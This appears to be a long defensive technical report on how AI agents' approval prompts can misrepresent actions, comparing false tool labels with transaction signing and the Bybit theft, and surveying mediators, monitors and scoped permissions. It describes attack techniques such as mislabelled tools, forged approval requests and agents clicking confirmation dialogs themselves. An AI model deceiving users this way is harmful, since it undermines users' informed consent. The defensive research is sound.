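An approval log has the same limits as the prompt it records. If the client logs the prompt's text, the arguments, the time and the click, the honest tool and the tampered tool produce the same entry. That entry is evidence that somebody approved a $5 donation at a particular moment, but it can't help determine whether the user authorized a change of address.

A click on a website's confirmation dialog may not have come from a person. At W3C's November 2025 session on agentic browsing, one participant pointed out that when a website asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes" itself. A dialog in the client's own interface is better evidence that a person clicked, provided that the agent can't operate it.

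The log also doesn't record whether the user paid attention. Someone who approves their fifty-first prompt without reading it leaves the same entry as someone who studied it for a minute.

A fair way to assign responsibility is to ask whether a careful reader of the recorded text would have refused. If the text was "Change your account email to an address you do not recognize", the user bears some responsibility for clicking Allow, although the attacker bears more. If the text was "Donate to the shelter", a careful reader would have clicked Allow too, so the log gives no reason to blame the user.

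### What approval still achieves

Approval works reasonably well against mistaken actions that the prompt describes accurately. If the model picks `donate_monthly` by accident and the client shows the title "Donate every month", the user has a good chance of catching the error. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action refused about 60% of the actions they hadn't asked for, while still approving nearly everything the task needed. Approval also works reasonably well when planted text leads the agent to call an accurately labeled tool.

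A prompt can also help even if its label is false, when it describes something the user didn't ask for. If a user asks only for the shelter's opening hours and the client shows "Donate to the shelter", they should refuse because the prompt doesn't match their request. An attacker with a tool falsely labelled as a donation therefore has to wait for somebody who wants to donate. This reduces the number of possible victims, though perhaps not by much on a charity's website.

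The record of an approval doesn't establish what the user authorized, but it remains useful after an attack. Felt and colleagues found that about 20% of their laboratory participants noticed and understood permissions fairly well, and suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews. Victims of a false tool could also help protect others if their clients kept logs. A donor who loses an account can report which tool they approved and when. The shelter can then search its records for other accounts whose email address changed within seconds of an approved donation, and warn those donors before the attacker resets their passwords.

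## How signatures, payments and crypto wallets show what is being authorized

The false donation prompt is a recent case of an older problem. Someone who signs a contract on a computer, pays a bill through a bank or moves cryptocurrency authorizes data they can't see directly. They rely on a screen to show it to them, and an attacker who controls the screen can show them something else. The usual remedy is a display that the attacker doesn't control.

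### What You See Is What You Sign

A digital signature on a file is strong evidence that the signer's key signed those exact bytes, but it is not evidence of what the signer's screen showed at the time.

In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic named the missing property "What You See Is What You Sign" (WYSIWYS). Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* explains that the text on the signer's screen must be demonstrably authentic, and that the signer must be able to sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

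*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) calls the statement "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because people see only one of several possible representations of a file, not its bits. The signature covers only the file's bytes, while the signer sees what a program displays from them. A different program, or the same program on another day, can display the file differently while the signature stays valid.

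Suppose the shelter signs a contract with a vet, and the price is a field that displays $500 until the end of the month and $5,000 afterward. The contract's bytes never change, so the signature still passes every check after the contract starts showing a price that the shelter never saw.

One remedy is to control the display as well as the file. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy viewer for documents in XML, a format that stores data separately from its appearance. The viewer uses signed stylesheets to turn the data into a readable page, so it can detect when someone has swapped a stylesheet.

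The viewer still runs on a computer that an attacker may control. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that tampering with this computer can wrongly make a signer liable or wrongly free them from liability. They add that signers often use machines they don't control, and that others can have strong financial reasons to manipulate those machines.

### Dynamic linking in EU payments

A payment is easier to display than a contract because it has two main facts, the amount and the recipient. EU law requires payment providers to tie the payer's approval to both.

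The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). They begin with strong customer authentication, in which the provider checks at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password, something they possess, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code that the provider accepts only once. For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

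1. The payer learns the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code.

The regulation leaves the technical method open. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device need not compute the code. One simple method would be

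*c = F(k, amount, payee, n)*

where *c* is the code, *k* a secret key, *n* a number used only once, and *F* a function whose output nobody can predict without the key.

Suppose a user approves a $5 payment to the shelter, and the approval produces the code *c = F(k, $5, shelter, n)*. An attacker intercepts the order and replaces the shelter's account with their own. The bank computes *F(k, $5, attacker, n)*, gets a different code and refuses the payment.

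The attacker could instead change the payee before the user approves. The bank would then issue a valid code for the attacker's account, but it would also have to show the user that account as the payee. Article 5 therefore requires providers to protect the integrity of the displayed information throughout the process. If an attacker could replace the payee's name on the screen, the user would approve the wrong payment, and the code would be valid for it.

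The user must therefore trust the bank to identify the payee and the device to display the bank's message. Many people make and approve payments on the same phone. The regulation requires protective measures for such devices, including a separate secure environment for the software. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority describes older hardware tokens that accept only digits, so they can't compute a code over a full account number that contains letters.

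A $5 donation might not require a code. Article 16 lets providers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Providers must apply strong authentication when a payer sets up a series of equal payments to the same payee. The authentication request could alert a donor whose single gift has become a monthly one, but Article 5 only requires the provider to show the amount and payee, not how often the payment will recur.

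Dynamic linking wouldn't stop the email change in the donation example, because the false tool never requests a payment and the bank has nothing to check. The absence of a bank prompt is weak evidence of an attack, since a genuine $5 payment can also go through without one.

### Wallets with their own screens

Cryptocurrency transactions don't need a bank. The owner of a coin controls it with a private key, and the network carries out any valid transaction signed with that key. Nobody can normally reverse the transaction, so the owner's last chance to catch an error is just before signing.

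A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the key and signs transactions. *SoK* (2024), a review of wallet security, explains that the key never leaves the device, which displays the transaction so the owner can verify it. Malware on the owner's computer can change what the computer shows, but not normally what the wallet's own screen shows. The review also describes a Ledger Nano model without a screen, whose owner couldn't verify what it was signing. The BitBox, which also has no screen, sends each transaction to the owner's phone for confirmation.

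A screen helps only if the device can interpret the data. In blind signing, the owner approves data whose meaning they can't see or haven't checked. The device may show only a fingerprint of the data or a long string of characters. In clear signing, the device decodes the data and displays named fields, such as the recipient and the amount. The Ethereum standard EIP-712 supports this by giving messages a defined structure, so a wallet can match the bytes to fields.

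In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) note that wallets often display such messages as raw data full of technical parameters. They surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When approving a request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few checked the expiration time or which network the request was for. Of the elements respondents rated, function names were the hardest to understand.

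In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated requests. Of these people, 40% would have signed a phishing request, nearly as many as would have signed an ordinary spending approval (43.3%). In a later experiment with 128 participants, a prototype that translated requests into plain language helped people identify risky ones and reduced their mental workload. This helps only if the translation is correct, so users also have to trust the software's developers.

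| System | What the person sees | Whom they must trust for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Document signed on a computer | One rendering of the file | The viewer's developer and whoever controls the computer |
| Bank payment with dynamic linking | The amount and payee | The bank, and the maker of the device that shows its message |
| Hardware wallet with blind signing | A fingerprint or undecoded data | Whoever described the transaction elsewhere, often a website's operator |
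| Hardware wallet with clear signing | Named fields | The device's maker and whoever defined what the fields mean |

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when the exchange Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

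The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange uses for storage rather than daily withdrawals. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, controlled the wallet and required signatures from at least three people. The signers managed the wallet through the website of an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), an interim report by the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit. DL News reports that a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions.

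Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the altered script, which had been publicly accessible:

1. A Bybit signer began an ordinary transfer on Safe's website.
2. The script recognized Bybit's wallet, saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet for approval.
3. After the signer approved, the script restored the original transfer and attached the signature for the other transaction.
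4. The website passed this combination on to the remaining signers, who again saw an ordinary transfer.
5. With enough signatures, the attackers submitted the hidden transaction to the network themselves.

Rivas and colleagues inferred what the signers saw on the website, and an account from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, supports their inference. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Zhou was the last to sign a routine transfer out of the cold wallet. He said the signers had verified the website's address and the details on the page looked correct. The data changed on its way to his Ledger hardware wallet, and he did not check it on the Ledger's screen before signing.

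The hidden transaction gave the attackers control of Bybit's wallet without moving any money. The wallet was a contract that held the funds and stored the address of a second contract, whose code determined what the wallet could do. The signed transaction made the wallet run a function from the attackers' contract as if it were the wallet's own code, an operation called a delegatecall. The function replaced the stored address with one belonging to the attackers. The wallet then ran their code, and they emptied it without any more signatures from Bybit.

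The attackers named their function `transfer` and gave it the same types of input as a standard token transfer. CertiK suggests an "upgrade" function might have aroused suspicion. A device that decoded the function's name would therefore still have shown the signer a name the attackers chose, just as the author of a false donation tool chooses its title.

Requiring three signatures gave less protection than it seems. If each signer had an independent chance *q* of catching a false transaction, the attack would get past all three with probability

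*(1 − q)³*

With *q* at one half, this is 1 in 8. But the signers were all reading the same tampered website, which showed what looked like an honest transfer. For anyone who relied only on the website, *q* was effectively zero, and adding more such signers would not have changed the result.

### Which check would have exposed the difference

A signer who compared the hardware wallet's data with the intended transfer could have found several differences. The destination was an unfamiliar contract, the amount was zero, and the operation type was 1 (a delegatecall) instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer. Rivas and colleagues consider the operation type the most important change.

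A careful signer might still have missed what that number meant, because Bybit had approved a similar-looking, legitimate delegatecall in January. It's also unclear how much the signers' devices displayed. Rivas and colleagues show that a hardware wallet with EIP-712 support could present the fields separately, but the instructions inside one field would still appear as an unreadable string because the standard doesn't specify how to decode one operation nested within another.

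Software could have made an easier check by testing the signature against the transfer. The altered script passed on a transfer with a signature for something else, so the test would have failed. Safe has since added a check of this kind to its servers. The check has to run somewhere the attackers don't control, because a tampered website could report that the signature was valid.

A preview of a transaction's outcome has the same limitation. CertiK compares Bybit with the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which attackers also displayed legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to hardware wallets. Neither manual reviews of the website nor simulations revealed the problem. CertiK recommends checking the data on a separate device that produces a short code, which the signer can compare with the one on the hardware wallet's screen.

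*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) proposes making this comparison automatic. The customer's confirmation goes directly to independent signers, not through the service that constructs the transaction. Each signer decodes the exact bytes, compares them with what the customer confirmed, and stops if it finds an effect it can't interpret. Permission to make ordinary withdrawals doesn't cover replacing a wallet's code, which requires a separate approval. Under this rule, the Bybit signers' approval of a transfer couldn't have authorized the change that gave the attackers control.

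Syed and colleagues tested the rules on artificial records. Their program rejected all 1,200 improper requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they removed the restriction on operation types, the program accepted a forbidden request to delegate control. These results show that the program follows its rules, but not that it could recognize the Bybit transaction, because each test record already named its operation. A real version would have to decode the operation from the transaction's bytes, which was also the difficult part for Bybit's signers.

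### How the theft resembles the false donation

In both cases, what looks like a routine payment hides a change of control. The donor approves a $5 donation, but the tool changes the email address that controls password resets. Bybit's signers approved what looked like a transfer, and the transaction changed the code that controlled their wallet. Neither change takes any money itself, but each lets the attacker take it later.

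In both cases, the attackers also tamper with a supplier's script. The script comes from the shelter's fundraising supplier in the donation example, and it came from the supplier of the wallet's website at Bybit. Rivas and colleagues say that pinning the JavaScript to a known version would have prevented the theft if the attackers could change the script but not the page that loaded it.

The Bybit attackers had a much stronger reason to deceive people. A compromised script on the shelter's page can already change the donor's email address without a click on Allow, but the script on Safe's website couldn't move Bybit's funds because the keys were in the signers' hardware wallets. The attackers needed the false display to get the signatures, so the authority objection fails for Bybit.

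The theft shows that trained staff responsible for more than a billion dollars can approve a false transaction when the website looks normal. No AI agent was involved, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used a false tool label this way.

### Signed transactions and tool calls

Bybit's signers had access to evidence that the donor lacks. The attackers' contract had been on the public blockchain for three days before the theft. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) note in *The Bybit Incident* that nobody had published its readable source code, so investigators had to decode it. The decoded function was a few lines long and clearly replaced a stored address instead of transferring anything. An independent device could have done the same analysis before the signers approved.

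This is possible because the signed bytes, together with public information, largely determine what a blockchain transaction does. The effect can be written as

*E = g(b, s)*

where *b* is the signed bytes, *s* the current state of the blockchain, and *g* the network's rules for running a transaction. The bytes identify the contract to run, the contract's code is part of the public state, and the rules are public too. A device that has all three can calculate the effect without trusting the website that proposed the transaction.

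The calculation can still become outdated. For example, the price in a currency exchange might change between signing and execution, or a contract's owner might replace its code. A device can warn its user about some of these possibilities, or the user can sign a transaction that fails if the price moves too far.

A tool call usually lacks this connection between the approved data and the effect. In the formula for the donation example, *E = f(a, s)*, the user approves the arguments *a*, but a remote server never sends the code *f* to the user's device. A WebMCP tool's function runs in the browser, but the site's server usually does the important part of the work. A local tool is the closest to a signed transaction, because its code is at least on the user's machine.

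*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts WYSIWYS ("what you see is what you sign") to agents that run commands on a user's computer, and compares these agents with crypto wallets. A wallet's transaction bytes are fixed, and a person can understand them after light decoding. An agent's action, by contrast, may reach the operating system as a low-level event, such as a file write or a network request, and an attacker may have disguised its purpose. The action may therefore be hard to explain, even for software that can observe it.

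Payments are a partial exception among tool calls, because a bank moves the money and can show the payer the real payee. Proposed payment mandates for agents rely on a similar check. No outside party checks changes to the shelter's own database. If the user approved the donation on a hardware device with its own screen, the device could correctly display `donate` and `amount: 5` and sign exactly that call, but the shelter's server could still respond by changing the email address.

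## Writing the prompt from the action instead of the label

An agent's client usually has less to work with than a hardware wallet, but it could still write its consent prompt from the action instead of from someone's description of it. In June 2026, Weng named this goal consent integrity, meaning that the action shown to the user is the action that executes.

Weng's paper is about coding agents, which often write their own approval requests. Researchers have shown that an attacker who controls such an agent can forge these requests. Weng therefore uses a mediator, a separate program between the agent and the rest of the computer, to write the prompt. The paper assumes the attacker controls everything the agent does and writes, but not the mediator.

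### The four conditions

Consent integrity requires four things of every consequential action:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes the prompt from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the prompt includes the security-relevant facts about the action, even if someone has disguised them.
3. Trusted path: the user sees and answers the prompt through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
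4. Binding: no other action can run under the user's approval.

The donation prompt fails the first condition because its title comes from the tool's author. A mediator would instead base the prompt on the request that the tool sends to the shelter's server. The prompt could then read "Send a new email address to your account settings", followed by the attacker's address, and the donor would refuse.

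Faithfulness depends on which facts count as security-relevant. Weng's list includes sending data over the network, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, permanently destroying data, gaining extra privileges and writing files outside the agent's workspace. Only sending data applies to the false donation, and it also applies to an honest one, so a mediator that used this list unchanged could show the donor the same warning for both. A list for websites would need to cover at least payments and changes to account recovery.

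A dialog in the browser's own interface can provide a trusted path if the agent can't operate the dialog. A dialog that a page opens through `requestUserInteraction` doesn't provide one, because the page draws it. But a trusted path only protects the channel, so in the donation example, the browser may have drawn the dialog correctly and still displayed the attacker's title.

How much binding protects the user depends on what counts as the action. The donor's approval was bound to a call to `donate` with an amount of 5, and the client ran exactly that call, but the email address still changed. If the donor had instead approved a specific payment request to the shelter's server, the request to change the email address would not have matched.

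### How the mediator handles a command

Suppose a coding agent wants to run `python3 setup.py`, the routine-looking command from an earlier example. In Weng's design, the mediator does the following:

1. It intercepts the command before it runs. Network requests, file writes and tool calls have to pass through it too.
2. It removes filler and decodes any part of the command that is encoded.
3. It opens `setup.py` and analyzes the script, since the command's own text says little about what will happen.
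4. It derives the security-relevant facts, for example that the script sends a file to an outside address.
5. If it can account for the action and finds nothing dangerous, it lets the command run without a prompt. Otherwise it shows the user the facts, with the agent's explanation clearly labeled as untrusted.
6. If the user approves, it ties the approval to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact action.

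Before anything runs, the mediator applies one rule:

*run A′ only if H(A′) = H(A)*

Here *A* is the action the user approved, *A′* is the action about to run, and *H* is the hash function.

The mediator also tracks where files come from. If the agent downloads a script and runs it later, the prompt shows that the command runs code from the network. If the agent wrote the script itself, the mediator can reuse the analysis it did when the script was written. For programs the agent builds locally, the mediator trusts the build tool without checking every outside component the tool brings in.

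### Actions that the mediator can't explain

No analyzer can classify every action. A compiled program, for example, may contain little that the mediator can read. Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee, under which the mediator must show every relevant fact that the analyzer in use can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the mediator must mark it uninspectable or high-risk instead of presenting it as safe.

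The goal is to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs and the mediator neither displayed the danger nor gave a warning. This is sensible because a user who knows that the software can't explain an action can at least ask somebody else or refuse. But if an honest donation tool and a false one are both marked "uninspectable", their prompts are identical again, and even a careful reader can't tell them apart.

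### What the prototype caught and missed

Weng prototyped the analysis, the prompt text and the hash check in about 500 lines of Python, but assumed the interception and the trusted path without implementing them. The evaluation used no human subjects or live agents, so it shows how well the prototype analyzes commands but not whether people would understand its prompts.

The main test used two public collections that Weng didn't write. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and supplied 1,330 commands. The other, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use and supplied 28,798. The table gives the results, with some percentages calculated from Weng's figures.

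| What the prototype did | Abuses of trusted programs | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let it pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but in most of those cases it only reported that it couldn't tell what the command would do. It gave this "uninspectable" warning even more often for ordinary commands, so on these figures the warning alone doesn't indicate an attack. A warning that names a danger is better evidence, since it appeared more than three times as often among the abuses as among ordinary commands. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different programs.

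Both kinds of error come largely from one setting, the list of programs that the prototype trusts. All 133 silently passed abuses used a program on the list. Most of them wrote files to temporary folders, and Weng counts 21 as real gaps in the analysis. 83.4% of the ordinary commands were marked "uninspectable" only because their program wasn't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed abuses. Weng argues that designers of this kind of mediator can choose how to balance the two kinds of error, but can't avoid the trade-off without examining programs more deeply, for example as they run.

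In everyday use, the share of commands that trigger a prompt might be lower than the 95.9% in this test. The tldr collection gives an obscure program the same weight as one that people use every hour, and a user's favorite programs could go on the trusted list. But even a much lower share could produce enough prompts to cause approval fatigue.

The 10.0% figure may also be optimistic, because Weng reached it by adding checks after an earlier version silently passed 15.0% of the same abuses. A new collection might expose other gaps. The prototype missed none of the 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote for the paper, but Weng warns against relying on this result because the same person wrote the analyzer.

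Hossain and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in a later monitor, which they tested with two small language models running as agents. It tracks which data went into each file and compares the next action with the user's original restrictions. If its record is incomplete, it returns "unknown". Without the monitor, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, that number fell to 13, and completed harmless tasks fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. But in a test with part of the record missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. So blocking unknowns prevents few harmless tasks as long as the monitor can observe nearly everything.

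### A card in the browser and a card on the phone

Later projects have built the parts that Weng assumed. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) implemented consent integrity for an agent that operates web pages. Their software reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form that the agent is about to submit, ignoring the text on the button. It displays these facts in the browser's own interface, where the page can't draw, and checks the action again just before sending it.

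They tested the card in 24 scenarios, with a program standing in for the person who approves. Without the card, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the language model. With the card, none succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The same team designed the card and the scenarios, so the 0% is weaker evidence than a result on another team's attacks would be.

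This approach suits the variant of WebMCP that turns HTML forms into tools. Before the donor presses the button, the browser can read where the form would send its data and what each field contains. A tool written as a JavaScript function is harder because its requests may not exist until the function runs. The browser would have to hold back each request while the function is running and ask the donor then.

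Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, moved the prompt to a second device. An agent sends its tool call to a gateway on another machine. The gateway writes a card from the call and shows it on the user's phone. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a value that includes the call's hash, and the gateway runs only the copy of the call that it stored. The passkey can't display what it signs, so the user still has to trust the page that shows the card.

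Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. The second device made no measurable difference compared with a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer. This was predictable because no experiment gave the attacker control of the computer's display.

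These experiments show that an accurate card helps when the agent misrepresents its call, but not that it helps when the tool misrepresents its effect. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the "effect" on the card consists of the tool's name, its arguments, its recipients and a broad category, such as "pay", set in the gateway's configuration. For the false donation tool, the card would accurately show a call to `donate` with an amount of 5.

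*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* goes further with a program called EffectGuard, which first does a dry run to work out what a call would change without making the change. The user approves that result, and EffectGuard checks just before execution that the real effect will stay within what the user approved. When users approved calls by tool, session or arguments, 7.8% of 1,377 proposed calls had a broader effect than the user had approved, compared with none under EffectGuard. This is a strong result for stale consent, but a dry run is reliable only if the tool reports its effects truthfully. A dishonest shelter could report a $5 donation during the dry run and change the email address during the real one.

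### What existing products offer

Some products and developer kits meet part of the definition. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in point at which software checks a policy before a call runs. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one, a form of interception. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit's approval design also binds each approval to a hash of the action and lets it be used only once. They report that Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the buyer sign a shopping cart after seeing it on a trusted surface. In their tests, most of the attacks that worked against real designs affected what the approver saw.

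They also audited ten software kits for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partly, and four let another party change the action after approval. The audit did not cover three well-known coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

| System | Where the prompt's text comes from | Where the user answers | What the approval covers |
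|---|---|---|---|
| Weng's prototype | The analyzed command | A trusted channel, assumed | A hash of the command |
| Irshad and colleagues' browser | The form about to be submitted | The browser's own interface | The form, checked again before sending |
| Kodathala and colleagues' gateway | The tool call | The user's phone | A hash of the call |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, in the audit | Left to the developer | The agent's own process | The exact arguments |

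Commercial agents are harder to assess because their code is usually closed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set a permission policy for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

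Kodathala and colleagues concluded from the interfaces of the audited kits that none produces a signed approval an outsider could verify. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a format for such a record. It argues that existing security tokens can identify a program or report an event, but don't express a person's advance approval of one exact action.

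### When the effect happens on a remote server

Weng's mediator can detect a request being sent to the shelter's server, but not what the server does with it. An accurate prompt can therefore reveal less when the deception happens on the server.

| Who changes the email address | What leaves the user's machine | What an accurate prompt could show |
|---|---|---|
| A tampered script on the shelter's page | A request to change the account's email address | The attacker's address, going to the account settings |
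| A remote giving service with a broad token | A $5 donation call and the token | $5 going to the service, with permission to change the account |
| The shelter's own server | An ordinary donation request | $5 going to the shelter |

The mediator exposes the tampered script completely, provided it understands the request. It gives the donor a useful warning about the giving service. Against a dishonest shelter it has nothing to report. Let *m* be everything that leaves the user's machine, and *R(m)* the prompt that a perfect mediator writes from it. If the honest and dishonest shelters receive the same request, then

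*m_honest = m_false, so R(m_honest) = R(m_false)*

A better analyzer wouldn't help, because nothing that passes through the user's machine differs between the two cases. The mediator could add "Your browser can't confirm what the shelter will do with this request", but the same is true of every remote tool, so users would soon stop reading the warning.

An accurate prompt can still show a request's destination, data and credentials. From the destination, the user could spot an advertiser's frame posing as the shelter's checkout, since the $5 would go to the advertiser's address. From the data, the user would see that a donation also sends the donor's income. The credentials matter most with the giving service, because if the client can determine what a token permits, the prompt could include "This service will also be able to change your shelter account."

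These facts cover much of what a dishonest operator gains from an approved call. The shelter can change an email address in its own database without the call, but it needs the call to get the agent's information about the donor, and the mediator can detect that information leaving.

Some systems also check where the data in a call came from. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, allows a sensitive call only if the user typed the exact bytes of each argument or accepted those bytes for that tool. This rule would stop a manipulated agent from quietly adding a recipient. It would not stop the false donation, because the call's only argument is the 5 that the donor approved and the attacker's address is in the tool's code.

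The same rule would catch the tampered script if the browser applied it to the outgoing request instead of the call, since the donor never typed or accepted the attacker's address. But ordinary requests also contain session codes, timestamps and other data that no user types. The browser would need exceptions for these, which an attacker would try to exploit.

### Asking again when a tool changes

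The hash in Weng's prototype covers one action, but an approval such as "always allow" covers many. To keep a changed tool from reusing such an approval, the client can bind it to the tool's whole definition:

*d = H(name, title, description, schema, hints)*

The client stores *d* when the user approves and computes it again before each call. If the value has changed, the old approval no longer applies and the client asks for a new one. Jones similarly writes in the guide to designing websites for agents that if a page changes a tool's identity or schema during a task, the client should review the tool again before using the new definition. According to W3C's April minutes, Johann Hofmann warned that helpful tools could turn hostile and said that agents would need safety mechanisms against this.

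The new prompt should show what has changed, for example "This tool now also asks for your income", because the donor can't judge the change from a second copy of the original prompt. Harmless edits are a problem, because correcting a spelling mistake changes *d* just as adding a field does. The client can't ignore all small edits, since adding the word "monthly" to a description may mean a much larger commitment.

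A client that has the tool's code can include it in the hash. For a WebMCP tool, the browser could include the text of the function and so detect when a page replaces the function but keeps the label. But a function can call other scripts or load instructions from a server, so its behavior can change while its text stays the same.

A hash can't cover code that never reaches the client. Suppose the shelter runs an honest donation tool for a year, and many donors choose "always allow". New managers then change the server so that every gift repeats monthly. The tool's name, description, schema and function stay the same, as does the request it sends, so *d* doesn't change and every old approval remains valid. If approvals expired after a few months, the client would prompt donors again, but with the same wording as before.

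## Limiting the harm of an approved false label

Once a donor has clicked Allow on a false label, the harm depends on what the approval lets the agent do. Approving a $5 donation should let the agent make that donation but not change an email address.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, retells a case of overly broad permissions that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write anywhere in a directory that held billing files. A user told it to save its output over one of those files, and it did. The case gave its name to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a legitimate program misuses its own authority on somebody else's instructions. The compiler would have done no damage if it had been allowed to write only one output file.

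### A credential that can pay $5 and do nothing else

Suppose the donor's bank gives the client a credential for this one donation, with four limits:

- The payee is the shelter's bank account.
- The total is at most $5.
- The credential works once.
- It expires ten minutes after the donor approves it.

The bank accepts a payment request *r* only if

*payee(r) = shelter, amount(r) ≤ $5, earlier uses = 0 and time(r) < expiry*

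A tool that swaps in the attacker's account fails the first test. A tool that turns the gift into a monthly charge gets one payment, and the bank refuses the second. The limit on uses also blocks repeated $5 charges within the ten minutes. If a tool changes its behavior a week after the approval, the credential has already expired. The credential is also useless for changing an email address, because the bank doesn't manage the shelter's accounts and the shelter's server has no reason to accept it.

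The bank, not the tool's author, has to enforce these limits. If a giving service holds an unrestricted token and promises to use it only for donations, that promise can be false, just as the label can.

A narrow credential also helps only if the tool has no broader one. The operator of a remote MCP server may have only the token that the client sends, in which case a donation-only token would prevent the email change. The tampered script on the shelter's page, however, already has the donor's signed-in session. The bank's credential would limit what the script could charge, but the script could still change the email address through that session.

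W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) already requires browsers to let users grant some of the permissions that a page requests together and refuse the rest. A client could do the same for a tool that requests both a payment and access to the account, so that the donor could allow the payment and refuse the access.

### Permissions with boundaries for MCP tools

Most people won't write limits like these by hand for every call. Existing MCP prompts usually offer "Allow once", which prompts the user again at the next call, or "Always allow", which covers every later call to the tool, whatever its arguments. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li et al., May 2026) describes an agent that emails a financial report. If the user chooses "Always allow", the agent can later email any file to anyone without asking. In the paper's user study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to dismiss prompts.

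Their alternative, ConLeash, is a program that sits between the client and the server and reduces each call to a boundary with four parts:

*φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩*

Here *l_i* is where the data comes from, *l_o* is where it goes, *τ* is whether it is sensitive, and *E* is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call *φ* falls within an earlier approval *φ′* if no part of it is broader:

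*φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if l_i ⊑ l_i′, l_o ⊑ l_o′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′*

ConLeash runs a call inside the boundary without a prompt, but for a call outside it, ConLeash asks the user and offers several scopes. If the user in the earlier sales-folder example had approved only that folder, they would have seen a new prompt when the agent tried to search the whole home directory. Users can also write rules in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", which no later approval can override. A language model translates the calls and the rules into ConLeash's categories, and fixed logic then makes the decision.

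Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated from the tool definitions of 13 real servers. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have triggered a prompt or a refusal. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved.

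| Consent method | Boundary crossings caught, of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 (2.1%) |
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |

The comparison with auto mode favors ConLeash, because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide what counted as crossing one. Auto mode instead checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and Li and colleagues call the two methods complementary.

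In the user study, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. More lasting permissions are an improvement only if their boundaries are right, but ConLeash did set a boundary on each one, unlike the ordinary prompts.

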